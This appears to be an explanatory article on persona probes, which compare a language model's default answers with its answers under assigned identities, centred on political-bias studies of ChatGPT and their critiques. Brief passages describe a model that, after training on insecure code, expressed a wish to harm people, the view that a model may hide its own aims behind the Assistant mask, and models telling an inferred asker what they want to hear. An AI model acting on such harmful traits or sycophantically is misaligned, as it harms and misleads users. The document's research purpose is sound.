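# Using assigned personas to measure a language model's default worldview

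## What a default voice is and why a persona might expose it

A persona probe is a way to study the assumptions of a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher asks the model a set of questions without assigning it an identity, asks them again after telling it to answer as particular kinds of people, and compares the results. The way the model answers without an assigned identity is its default voice. An assigned identity is a persona, and the difference between the two sets of answers is the persona shift. The method is meant to reveal the worldview behind the default voice, which is its picture of people and the world, of what anyone can know, and of what matters.

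One ordinary survey question is "What is the main reason that some people in this country are poor?" The three answers below are invented for illustration.

- With no identity: "Poverty has many causes, including low wages, unequal schooling, poor health and discrimination. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes."
- As a devout voter in a farming county: "Some folks get knocked down and some never learned to work. Either way it falls to family and church to get them up again."
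- As an activist in a big city: "Because somebody makes money from it. Rents go up, wages don't, and the people who write the rules like it that way."

The assumptions in the answer with no identity are easier to see beside the other two answers, because it sounds neutral when read alone. It treats poverty as an effect with measurable causes and leaves the matter to researchers. It places no blame on the poor or on anyone who profits from them, and no duty on anyone to help. This position may be correct, but many people would dispute it, and the only disagreement the answer mentions is among researchers about how much each cause contributes.

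### How a model comes to answer as anyone

A language model is first trained to continue text, using a vast collection of human writing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next word given the words so far. To generate text, a program draws one word from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. A model with only this training is called a base model. Given a survey question, it might well continue with more survey questions, since they often appear together on a page.

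Developers can turn a base model into a rough assistant without further training. They put a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's message, so that the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would reply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites a 2021 version that used fourteen sample conversations. Developers now also post-train the model on many dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its parameters to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

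The script now takes the form of a system prompt, a block of instructions that whoever runs the model places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Researchers normally assign a persona there, with a line such as "You are a retired farmer". Google's Gemma-3-27B has no separate slot for a system prompt, so *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) put the persona instruction at the top of the user's message and used the same message without it as the default condition. Phrasing also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports fewer stereotyped self-descriptions when the prompt gave the persona a name or took the form of an interview.

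An assigned persona sets the role the model answers in, while an asker cue, such as "I'm a conservative and I'd like your view", describes the user. Either can change the answers. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates the two by testing every description of the user both with and without an assigned persona. According to the paper, the model "responds as itself" in the runs without one, which assumes that it has a self to respond as.

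### The unmarked case

Linguists call a form "unmarked" when it passes as neutral because nothing has been added to it. "Lion" is unmarked, for example, and "lioness" is marked. People ask how old a child is, even a very young one, because "how young is she?" presupposes youth. Roman Jakobson, who helped develop the idea in the 1930s, explained that a marked form indicates that a property is present, while the unmarked form leaves open whether it is. Later writers applied the idea to social categories, observing, for instance, that American texts tend to mention a person's race only when the person is not white.

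Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, applied it to language models. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself", across fifteen combinations of race and gender. They then looked for words that set each group's descriptions apart from those of white people and of men. A simple classifier sorted the GPT-4 descriptions by group with 96% accuracy, even after every explicit reference to race and gender was removed.

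Cheng and colleagues' baseline differs slightly from the one a persona probe needs. They chose "white" and "man" as the unmarked categories in advance, based on earlier research on web text, and noted that such categories depend on context. They then prompted for those identities by name. One resulting white man describes pale skin that reddens in the sun, a detail a white man might never mention unprompted. Naming the default identity makes it marked, so a persona probe leaves identity unspecified, and the researcher has to find out what perspective the resulting voice reflects.

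Jakobson's formulation also gives a reason not to treat an omission as a denial. The word "lion" leaves the animal's sex open, and an answer about poverty that doesn't mention God likewise doesn't deny God. If the devout persona mentions the church and the default answer doesn't, the model may be assuming that religion has no bearing on poverty, or it may just be keeping the answer short. Only further questions can distinguish these explanations.

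### The persona selection model

Whether a default voice has a worldview worth looking for depends on what post-training does to a base model. Much recent research starts from the account of post-training given by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They build on earlier writers, including Shanahan, and do not claim that the core idea is original.

To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference while David secretly wants the same job, a base model has to track what each of them wants and knows. Over an enormous body of text, this kind of prediction teaches the model to simulate a great range of characters, including real people, fictional ones, and robots from science fiction. Marks and colleagues call all of these characters personas, whether or not anyone has assigned them. Post-training then selects one character, which they call the Assistant,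 and refines it.

In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pre-training produces a probability distribution over characters, and each post-training example works as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. For a candidate character h, a prompt x and a reply y, one can write this as Bayes' rule:

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h)

Training a model on a reply makes it more likely to play characters who would probably have given that reply, and less likely to play others. This explains some otherwise baffling results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began expressing a wish to harm people. Another model, trained on archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states. The training favoured a malicious programmer in the first case and someone living in the nineteenth century in the second, and each model also took on other traits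 of that character.

The same mechanism could give a model views that nobody chose. Developers presumably write many training examples about accuracy and harm, and few about why people are poor. If post-training picks out a character, the model will answer questions about poverty the way careful, well-informed, helpful speakers tend to. The blogger nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, stressed how much the Assistant's specification leaves undefined. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, a reply to the persona selection model, compares this to an actor who gets half a page of description and has to improvise the rest.

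*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant's values as inherited from fragments of many speakers, which could make them a patchwork. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives a more specific source. It reports that assistants fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters absorbed traits from the characters they resembled. Measurements inside several models put the default Assistant close to helpful professional types, so a reasonable guess, which a persona probe can check, is that the default voice shares the outlook of educated professionals.

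Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives the pre-training text less weight. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, he argued that post-training applies so much optimisation that it swamps the base model's leanings. He was discussing whether writing about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous, and developers train hard against that danger. The base model's leanings are more likely to survive on topics that post-training barely touches. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports mixed evidence. Across pairs of models before and after post-training, the average size of persona effects ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the base model's, while their direction generally held. In the open model OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training amplified the effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, yet the contrasts between genders shrank in all three tasks. So a large persona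 shift on religion and a small one on gender may reflect the training recipe as much as any worldview.

In the persona selection model, post-training also leaves a distribution over possible characters rather than one coherent Assistant, and the conversation keeps reshaping that distribution. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If the player regenerates the model's final reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because no object was fixed in advance. A default voice is likewise a spread of possible answers, and a probe that collects one answer per question takes only one sample from that spread each time.

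### A simulator or a mask

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one end, the model is a neutral engine, like an operating system or the physics of a simulated world, that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for reasons that may be impossible to understand.

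On the simulator reading, the question of what the model itself believes has no answer. Shanahan and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". There can still be a default worldview, which belongs to the character the model plays when nobody asks for another one. A persona probe compares that character with others, and on this reading there is no underlying belief for it to miss. The finding holds only for the exact prompt that produced the default voice, because a different prompt may call up a slightly different Assistant.

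If the mask reading is right, an agent with a deeper worldview sits behind the Assistant, but the default and persona answers are both performances, so subtracting one from the other may not reveal that worldview. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case in which a simple mechanism picks the character to suit the situation. The default voice might then belong to one character on questions about tax and another on questions about grief, and an average over both would describe neither.

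Their most interesting evidence comes from an experiment with a coin toss. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who would assign a harmless probability puzzle if the coin came up heads and a plan for poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result. The model completed it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference persisted across 50 variations, while the base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. A purely neutral simulator of users should not favor either outcome. But the result comes from one model, and they point out that it fits the views at both ends of their range: either the model has preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits leak into other characters' lines.

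If the Assistant's voice leaks into a persona, such as a devout rural voter, the two will differ less than they should, and the probe will understate how unusual the default is. There are hints of such leakage. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was asked, while playing an engineer, whether it was a language model, and it said it was both. Personas can still be recognised, however. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier given posts and comments by role-playing models picked the right persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, against 2.3% by chance. This doesn't rule out leakage, because a recognisable persona can still contain much of the Assistant's voice.

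The philosopher David Chalmers objects to treating the Assistant as one role among many. In a debate with Lindsey, he argued that Claude does not role-play the Assistant but "realizes" it. Lindsey asked what a model is then doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* partly agrees with Chalmers, arguing that a model which takes itself for Kennedy will keep running into coding tasks and other things that make no sense for a 1960s president, whereas one which takes itself for an AI assistant will find that its situation fits. If that is right, the default voice should be steadier than any assigned persona, and a researcher can measure whether it is. The method does not require settling whether models truly believe anything. It only needs a worldview made of what Chalmers calls "quasi-beliefs" in the abstract of a seminar for the Simons Foundation,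 *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*.

### Three claims of increasing strength

A persona probe might support the claim that, on a given set of questions, the default voice answers more like urban graduates than like rural churchgoers. This requires repeated answers to the same questions, a measure of distance between answers, and either survey data from the groups or personas that someone has checked against them. A caricatured persona can distort the comparison. In a made-up example, real rural voters average 6 on a ten-point scale of support for church charity, the rural persona answers 9, and the default voice answers 4. The persona makes the gap between the default voice and rural voters look like 5 points when it is 2.

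A model's position on a question is not enough to establish its assumptions, because people can reach the same position from different premises. A monk and an environmental campaigner may both agree, for different reasons, that people buy too much. To show that the default voice assumes poverty is a technical problem, a researcher would want to find that premise in answers to questions on different subjects, under different wordings, and in free writing that didn't require it. The researcher would also have to decide how to interpret answers that omit the premise, since omitting it is not the same as rejecting it.

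The strongest claim concerns dispositions, which are stable tendencies that show in what a model does as well as in its stated opinions. The rural persona may praise church charity in a survey but, when asked to draft a town budget, produce the same one as the default. That would be surface imitation, a change of wording or opinion that carries over to nothing else. A real disposition allows some variation, as long as behaviour responds to the situation in a consistent way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives the example of a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends while keeping the same values. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* estimates how strongly Gemma favoured each of 500 tasks under fifteen personas and in the default condition. Choosing between tasks is closer to behaviour than agreeing with a statement, but it doesn't show how the model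 would carry out a task.

### How silicon sampling differs

Researchers also use personas for silicon sampling, an older and more popular practice in which they give a model a questionnaire under many personas and use the answers in place of a survey of real people. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) places this within a wider tradition of using persona-conditioned models in place of human participants in social science. A persona probe can use the same prompts, but it studies the model's default voice, which a pollster would treat as contamination in the answers. Claims about the default's position still depend on how accurately the model portrays people, because a default close to the model's idea of a rural voter may be far from any actual rural voter.

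## The basic comparison: default answers beside persona answers

The simplest persona probe compares a model's default answers with the answers it gives when asked to play two opposed kinds of people. *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) did this with American Democrats and Republicans and reported that ChatGPT leaned clearly towards the Democrats. The study drew newspaper coverage and a sharp rebuttal. Together, the study and the rebuttal covered most of the method's possible problems.

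### Sixty-two statements, a hundred times

The questions came from the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Its 62 statements include "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". The model had to pick "strongly disagree" (scored 0), "disagree" (1), "agree" (2) or "strongly agree" (3), with no middle option. For each statement, Motoki and colleagues collected the model's own answer and its answers as an average Democrat and an average Republican. They also had it answer as a radical Democrat and a radical Republican.

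Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the researchers gave it the whole questionnaire 100 times, shuffling the statements each time. On the statement about supporting one's country, the default answers averaged 1.42, the average Democrat persona's 1.43 and the average Republican persona's 2.41. They then bootstrapped these means by drawing 100 answers at random from the 100 collected, returning each one before drawing the next, taking the average, and repeating this 1,000 times. The result is almost the same as the ordinary mean. Bootstrapping can estimate how uncertain a mean is, but it can't remove an error common to all 100 rounds.

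### The regression

To compare the default with a persona across the whole questionnaire, Motoki and colleagues fitted a straight line:

DefaultGPTᵢ = β₀ + β₁ · PoliticalGPTᵢ + εᵢ

Here i is the statement's number, DefaultGPTᵢ is the default's mean answer to it, PoliticalGPTᵢ is the persona's mean answer, and εᵢ is the part of the default's answer that the line doesn't explain. The slope β₁ is positive if the default tends to agree more with statements that the persona agrees with more, negative if it tends to agree less with them, and zero if the persona's answers don't help predict the default's. Standardizing the slope means rescaling both sets of answers to have the same spread. With only one predictor, the standardized slope is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1.

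| Persona | Slope β₁ | Constant β₀ | Standardized slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.838 | 0.123 | 0.957 |
| Radical Democrat | 0.601 | 0.478 | 0.935 |
| Average Republican | −0.193 | 1.679 | −0.118 |
| Radical Republican | −0.916 | 2.793 | −0.859 |

The default answers closely tracked the average Democrat persona's. They had little relation to the average Republican persona's, with a slope of −0.193 that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only the radical Republican persona's answers were opposite to the default ones.

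Motoki and colleagues describe the constant β₀ as the average disagreement between default and persona, with 0 for perfect agreement and 3 for perfect disagreement. That description works only at those two extremes. In general, the constant is the default answer that the fitted line predicts for a statement the persona scores 0. If the slope were zero, the constant would equal the default's average answer over the questionnaire, however far the persona was from it. So the rise from 0.123 to 1.679 doesn't measure how much further the Republican persona is from the default.

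The correlation doesn't measure distance either. A persona that scored every statement exactly one point higher than the default would correlate with it perfectly. The study's data contain a milder example. On the four-point scale, the default and the average Democrat gave nearly the same answer on whether abortion should always be illegal when the woman's life is not in danger, at 0.63 and 0.66. When the team repeated the questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 10, the default averaged 1.73, the Democrat 4.17 and the Republican 8.06. The default and the Democrat were now about a quarter of the scale apart, yet the questionnaire's overall correlations were similar to those on the four-point scale.

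### Four checks

The radical personas tested whether a stronger persona changes the result, as it should if the model can tell an ordinary partisan from an extreme one. The result did change on the Republican side. On the Democratic side, the standardized slope hardly changed, but the raw slope fell from 0.838 to 0.601 because the radical persona's answers varied more widely than the default answers.

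As a placebo test, Motoki and colleagues had ChatGPT write a set of politically neutral statements, such as "People would rather have a relaxing vacation than a busy one". The default answers to these correlated strongly, and about equally, with the answers of both parties' personas, so the party labels alone don't make the personas' answers diverge. The test is weaker than it looks, because the statements are about what people in general prefer, which a respondent's own politics hardly affects. Some statements also aren't obviously neutral, such as the one that people would rather use public transport than drive.

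The pattern also held abroad. The default answers correlated at 0.97 with those of a Lula-supporter persona in Brazil and at 0.98 with those of a Labour-supporter persona in Britain, and negatively with those of the opposing personas.

The most awkward results came from the profession personas. The economist, journalist, professor and government employee all answered much like the Democrat, as surveys of those professions suggest they would, though a correlation of 0.94 is high for journalists, 44% of whom describe themselves as "middle of the road". The businessman answered more like the Republican, but by a smaller margin than the team had expected. The military persona answered more like the Democrat, although people who serve or have served in the American military lean modestly Republican (34%, against 29% Democrat, in the survey that Motoki and colleagues cite).

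"More Human than Human" treats the military persona's answers as further evidence that ChatGPT favours Democrats. Those answers are at least as good a reason to doubt the personas. If the model can't portray a soldier's politics accurately, its portrayal of a Republican needs to be checked before researchers use it to measure the model's default views.

### The rebuttal

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's first objection, in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, was that the study had used text-davinci-003, an older relative of the models then running ChatGPT. This was a fair complaint about a paper with "ChatGPT" in its title, but the choice of model probably made little difference to the result. Data scientist Colin Fraser tried the same prompt on ChatGPT itself and, according to Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*,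 also got answers that mostly agreed with the Democrat, as long as he kept the original wording.

The forced choice matters more. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor describe asking ChatGPT for its opinion on the 62 statements in plain conversation. GPT-4 declined to give one on 52 of them (84%), answered directly on five, and disclaimed any personal opinion before offering a view on the other five. GPT-3.5 declined on 33. When they made the models choose from a list of options, both answered directly about 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 had never declined under the study's own prompt, which required a bare list in a fixed format. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that OpenAI had trained its models to follow such formats closely because the output usually goes to another program, which might break if it received an explanation.

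By default, then, GPT-4 refused to answer on most of these statements. A reader replied under the post that a model which declines to give opinions will still bring the same slant to its discussion of the topic. If so, pressing the model for an answer is one way to find that slant. But the result then describes what the model picks when pressed, so a study should also report how often it declines when it isn't pressed.

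Narayanan and Kapoor would have preferred evidence from real conversations, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI can, and it has since estimated in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. It also reports that its models show moderate bias when a prompt is emotionally charged. The percentage covers all responses, most of which presumably have nothing to do with politics, and OpenAI chose the definition of bias. The percentage also doesn't show where the default voice stands when politics does come up.

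The most damaging objection is that ChatGPT's agreement with the Democrat may depend on the order in which the prompt named the parties. The study put all 62 statements into a single prompt and asked for a line on each, giving the statement, the default answer ("your choice"), the average Democrat's choice and the average Republican's choice, in that order. When Fraser swapped the two parties, ChatGPT agreed with the Republican most of the time. In his tests, it agreed with whichever party the prompt named first 81% of the time.

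Motoki and colleagues shuffled the statements in every round but kept the parties in the same order. Running a hundred rounds makes the random error small but does not reduce an order effect like this one.

### How answers in one reply copy one another

A model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. Suppose the model has just written "agree" as its own choice. When it reaches the Democrat's column, that "agree" is a few words back on the same line and is easy to repeat. After thirty lines that run "agree, agree, disagree" or "disagree, disagree, agree", the model can continue the pattern of "same, then opposite" whatever the next statement is about. This habit makes the default look like a Democrat under the original order and like a Republican with the parties swapped.

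AI Snake Oil also reports strong evidence of a cruder failure, in which the model loses track of its task partway through the list and gives the same answer to every remaining statement. The published data are consistent with this. On each of the 62 statements, the average Democrat persona's answers ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" over the 100 rounds. At least once, this persona strongly agreed that "Our race has many superior qualities", a statement on which the default never went beyond "disagree". A column that sometimes repeated one answer for a whole reply would produce this range, although summary statistics can't prove that this happened. The British run shows no sign of the failure. The Labour persona never agreed with the statement about race, and the correlation with the default was still 0.98. Repeated answers therefore can't be the whole explanation, though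 an order effect could have affected the British run too.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this kind of influence directly in 22 open models. He fixed a model's answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then put a different question about chess to it. The two versions of the conversation were the same except for a single word, the first answer. He defined the coupling between the questions as

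κ = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No)

where a₁ is the answer he fixed, q₂ is the second question, and ℓ is the logarithm of the odds that the model answers yes to it. A positive κ means that the first answer pulls the second one along. Across 3,600 pairs of questions the first answer systematically shifted the second, though nothing in the conversation asked for consistency. Armstrong also found where the influence travels. In each model, one direction in the internal activity carried most of it, and removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect.

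For some pairs of questions, though, answering yes to the first made a yes to the second less likely, and in one model, changing only the system prompt reversed the sign of the mechanism that uses the earlier answer. The Republican column might therefore become less like the columns before it while the Democrat column becomes more like them. But Armstrong studied different questions under one identity, and the 2023 prompt posed the same question under three, so his numbers don't apply to it.

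*SCBO* (2026) describes a method for simulating survey respondents that deliberately puts related questions in one prompt, so that later answers can build on earlier ones. This makes sense for a single respondent, whose answers should be consistent, but not for three people who are supposed to have answered separately. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, offers the usual options: all the questions in one prompt, one question after another in the same conversation, or a new conversation for every question. The model has no earlier answers to copy only when every question is asked in a new conversation for every identity.

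Asking for all the answers in one prompt has another drawback. Unlike an ordinary user's question, a prompt that requests "your choice" alongside those of a Democrat and a Republican makes clear that the subject is party politics, and it may give the model an idea of who is asking.

### The model as its own ruler

Separate conversations would cure the copying but leave a deeper problem. The study measured the default's distance from Democrats and Republicans, and the same model supplied the default, the Democrats and the Republicans. Let D be the default's answer to a question, P the persona's answer, and H the average answer of the real people whom the persona stands for. Then

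D − P = (D − H) − (P − H)

The probe measures the left side, but a claim about real people requires D − H. The remaining term, P − H, is the persona's error, and its size can't be determined from the model's output. Running more rounds makes the estimate of the left side more precise but doesn't remove this error.

One likely source of error is that the model's default answers leak into its persona answers. Suppose a persona's answer P mixes the answer of real party members, H, with the default answer, D, so that P = (1 − λ)H + λD, where λ is the default's share. Then D − P = (1 − λ)(D − H), and if λ is one half, the measured distance is half the true distance. If leakage affected both parties' personas equally, the default would still look closer to the party it is actually closer to. If it affected the Democrat persona more, the default would look more Democratic than it is. A correlation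 of 0.957 between the default and the model's average Democrat could therefore mean that the default answers like real Democrats, or that the persona mostly gives the default's answers.

Some of the published answers suggest that the personas may not represent the parties accurately. The average Democrat persona agreed more than the average Republican that the rich are too highly taxed, by 1.50 to 1.06, which reverses the parties' usual positions. The radical personas matched those positions, with the Democrat at 0.90 and the Republican at 1.76. Motoki and colleagues defended the personas by citing earlier research in which models had reproduced the answers of human groups, and ChatGPT's own definitions of an average and a radical Democrat. The definitions are reasonable, but a model can define a Democrat correctly and still get a Democrat's answers to 62 statements wrong.

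Once the copying is removed, their comparison supports the narrower claim that the model's default answers resemble its portrayal of a Democrat more than its portrayal of a Republican. This is useful for studying, for instance, which views a model treats as ordinary and which it treats as partisan. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found something similar using cues about who was asking. When ChatGPT had no information about the user, its answers were closest to those it gave left-leaning users. That study, too, compared the model's output only with more of its own output.

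Studies that measured default answers against a standard other than persona answers have mostly found a left lean too, at least on questionnaires. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) gave both models the Political Compass 100 times without a persona, and the quiz's own scoring placed both in the libertarian left. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared 66 models with 184 elected members of the Swiss National Council who had filled in the same 75-question survey. Agreement with the models fell steadily from the left of the chamber to the right. But when he put 48 real Swiss referendums to nine leading models, they voted more like cautious centrists. Fraser's reversal therefore undermines the 2023 study as evidence but doesn't show that its conclusion was wrong.

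Comparing a model with real people instead of personas can also mislead. Becchetti and Solferino (2025), in *Unveiling Biases in AI*, asked ChatGPT 16 questions from the European Social Survey, a long-running study of public opinion. They then looked for groups of respondents that matched it, meaning that ChatGPT's answer fell within the margin of error of the group's average. On a left-right scale from 1 to 11, ChatGPT placed itself at 4.65, slightly left of centre, while the matching groups stood on average 2.84 points further left, close to the end of the scale. Averages rarely reach the ends of a scale, because people in any group disagree. A firm answer from ChatGPT can therefore match only the most extreme groups, even if plenty of moderates gave exactly that answer. This procedure exaggerates ChatGPT's leftward lean, though the lean may be real.

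### What the 2025 follow-up repaired

Two years later, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) changed much of the design. It used GPT-4, gave each persona its own prompt, and collected 200 rounds. The standard for left and right now came from a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Respondents counted as left-wing if they felt warmly towards Joe Biden and coldly towards Donald Trump, and as right-wing if the reverse. The new design answers the complaint about the old model. It also answers Fraser's objection, since no reply contains two parties whose order could matter, and in the survey comparison the left-wing and right-wing answers come from real people instead of the model.

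The follow-up replaced the default answers with those of another persona. GPT-4 answered as an "average American", and the prompt stated that the answers should not count as ChatGPT's own opinions. Motoki and colleagues regressed this persona's answers to 19 questions on those of real left-wing Americans, and did the same with the average answers of all real respondents. The slope was 0.752 for the persona and 0.447 for the real average, and they concluded that GPT-4's average American is further left than the actual one.

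That conclusion is less certain than it looks. The main measure in 2023 was correlation, whose size is the square root of a regression's R². It is about 0.73 for the persona and 0.80 for the real public, so by that measure the real public resembles the left more closely. The persona's slope is steeper only because its answers are nearly twice as spread out as the public's. This could happen without any political lean if the persona always gives the majority's answer. When 60% of Americans choose one option and 40% the other, the public's average is near the middle, while such a persona's answer is at one end. The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on 19 questions. If the two slopes are treated as independent, the difference between them is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 2.

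The prompt still required "just the options chosen", so the choice was as forced as before. It also still presented all the questions together, so one answer could influence the next.

In a second experiment, GPT-4 wrote short opinion essays instead of answering multiple-choice questions. It covered each of the survey's 19 themes from a "general", a left-wing and a right-wing perspective, in separate requests, and another language model scored how closely the general essays matched the others. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes, closer to the right-wing ones on four, including American military supremacy, and tied on two. This design avoids both the forced choice and the shared reply, but the comparison still depends on GPT-4's own idea of left and right. Motoki and colleagues treat the general perspective as what most users would get. However, asking for that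 perspective still instructs GPT-4 whose view to take, and a user who simply asks for an essay gives no such instruction.

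## Setting the baseline: what the model assumes when told nothing

A persona shift is measured from the default condition, so a mistake in that condition affects every result. The 2025 follow-up to the ChatGPT study made an obvious mistake by substituting an "average American" for the default. Subtler mistakes are harder to avoid, because even a bare multiple-choice question can give a model cues about who is asking and what answer that person hopes to hear.

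### Candidates for the default condition

The simplest baseline is an empty system prompt followed by the question. It assigns no role, so the answer depends only on the model's training and the question. It doesn't reproduce what most people see, though, because ChatGPT and similar products add the company's own instructions, which are absent when a researcher uses the model through its programming interface (the API).

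Many researchers write "You are a helpful assistant" instead. This has the same form as "You are a retired farmer", so only the role changes between the default and the persona. But a helpful assistant is also a role, and telling a model to be helpful may make it more likely to give answers that please the user. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig et al., 2026), a study of environmental attitudes, used both versions as baselines.

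A researcher can also tell the model to answer as itself. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) did this with 42 statements about the model, to be rated from 1 to 7. The prompt read "Respond to the statement as yourself, not as a simulated persona", and it ruled out answers based on what an AI "should" or "would" say. That makes some sense for statements about a model's own condition, but it could backfire in a persona probe. If the default voice belongs to a character that post-training selected, a model that sets aside what an AI would say may drop the character being studied. The prompt also differs from ordinary use, where people don't mention simulated personas.

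For a persona probe, the empty prompt is the best main condition, because the other two add an assumption about who is speaking. "Helpful assistant" is still worth running as a check. If the two prompts produce different answers, the researcher needs to find out whether any small change in wording would have done the same.

### A noise floor from thirty paraphrases

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2025), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, measured how much wording alone matters. They gave seven models 162 personas, including "gay person" and "Fidel Castro", and 30 controls. The controls were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4, such as "supportive aide" and "useful helper". Since the paraphrases mean roughly the same thing, differences among their results should come from the model's sensitivity to wording. The spread of these results is the noise floor that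 a shift must exceed before it can be attributed to a persona.

One simple test is whether a persona's result lies outside the range of the 30 controls. If the persona acted as just another paraphrase, this would happen by chance 2 times in 31, or about 6%. Testing 162 personas should therefore produce about ten false alarms on each measure.

Results varied more across personas than across the controls in every evaluation. The largest gap was on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 38.56 percentage points between its best persona ("asexual person") and its worst ("person with fascism ideology"). The control results tended to stay close to those with no persona.

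Even rewording the default prompt can change a model's measured attitudes, however. Luz de Araujo and Roth also gave the models questionnaires on seven attitudes, including empathy, traditionalism and racist beliefs. Switching between paraphrases of "helpful assistant" produced statistically significant differences in 35 of the 49 combinations of model and attitude, compared with 44 when switching between real personas. A significance test therefore barely distinguishes a persona from a reworded assistant prompt, so researchers have to compare the sizes of the shifts.

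In some cases, the control personas also all differed from the empty prompt in the same direction. GPT-3.5 rated a set of tweets as more racist with control personas than with no persona. The measured effect of a persona on that task would depend on whether the researcher used the control personas or the empty prompt as the baseline, so a study should report both.

Some of the 30 paraphrases, including "dependable underling", "capable aide-de-camp" and "competent second-in-command", imply rank as well as helpfulness. If the model answers more deferentially as an underling than as an assistant, the noise floor comes out too high and a real persona shift can look like noise. A team that reuses the method should drop any paraphrases that describe a different job. It should also repeat each prompt. Luz de Araujo and Roth collected one answer per question, always taking the model's most likely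 next word, so their floor covers differences in wording but not random variation between runs.

### The same questions from different askers

The control paraphrases change who the model is supposed to be but leave it to infer who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tests whether that inference affects the answers through sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear.

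Törnberg and Schimmel questioned six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a 25-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, for which they had the answers of real Democrats and Republicans. They asked everything once with no system prompt and nothing before the question. They then asked the Political Compass, the Pew quiz and the 500 panel questions that divide the parties most under six conditions, for 30,990 responses in all.

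The main asker cues were the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" and the same sentence with "progressive Democrat". For panel questions, Törnberg and Schimmel used a normalised Wasserstein distance to measure how far each answer was from the answers of each party's supporters. When a model gives one answer, the distance is the average number of steps along the ordered options between that answer and the supporters' answers, divided by the length of the scale.

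When the prompt gave no cue about who was asking, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. The table below shows how the cues changed the results on the 500 panel questions. Its last column comes from a separate test on the 30 most partisan questions, in which the models first predicted which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats than to Republicans | Models thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
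|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Not described | 70–77% | 75% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

On the Political Compass, the conservative cue moved five of the six models to the right of the midpoint. GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2. Introducing the asker as a university researcher auditing AI, with no party mentioned, had little effect, and the share of answers closer to Democrats stayed within 5 points of the default in every model.

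A model might treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, since it could easily apply the phrase to itself. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the effect. It can't easily explain all of it, because the answers also moved right, though less far, when the prompt identified the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which gave the model no view to adopt.

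Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to describe who was probably asking when the prompt gave no clue. Of 353 descriptions, 94% were of a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and in 91% the models gave the multiple-choice format as the reason. Since people often regard academics as left-leaning, Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the default lean may result in substantial part from the models accommodating an imagined academic.

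### How much of the default lean is accommodation?

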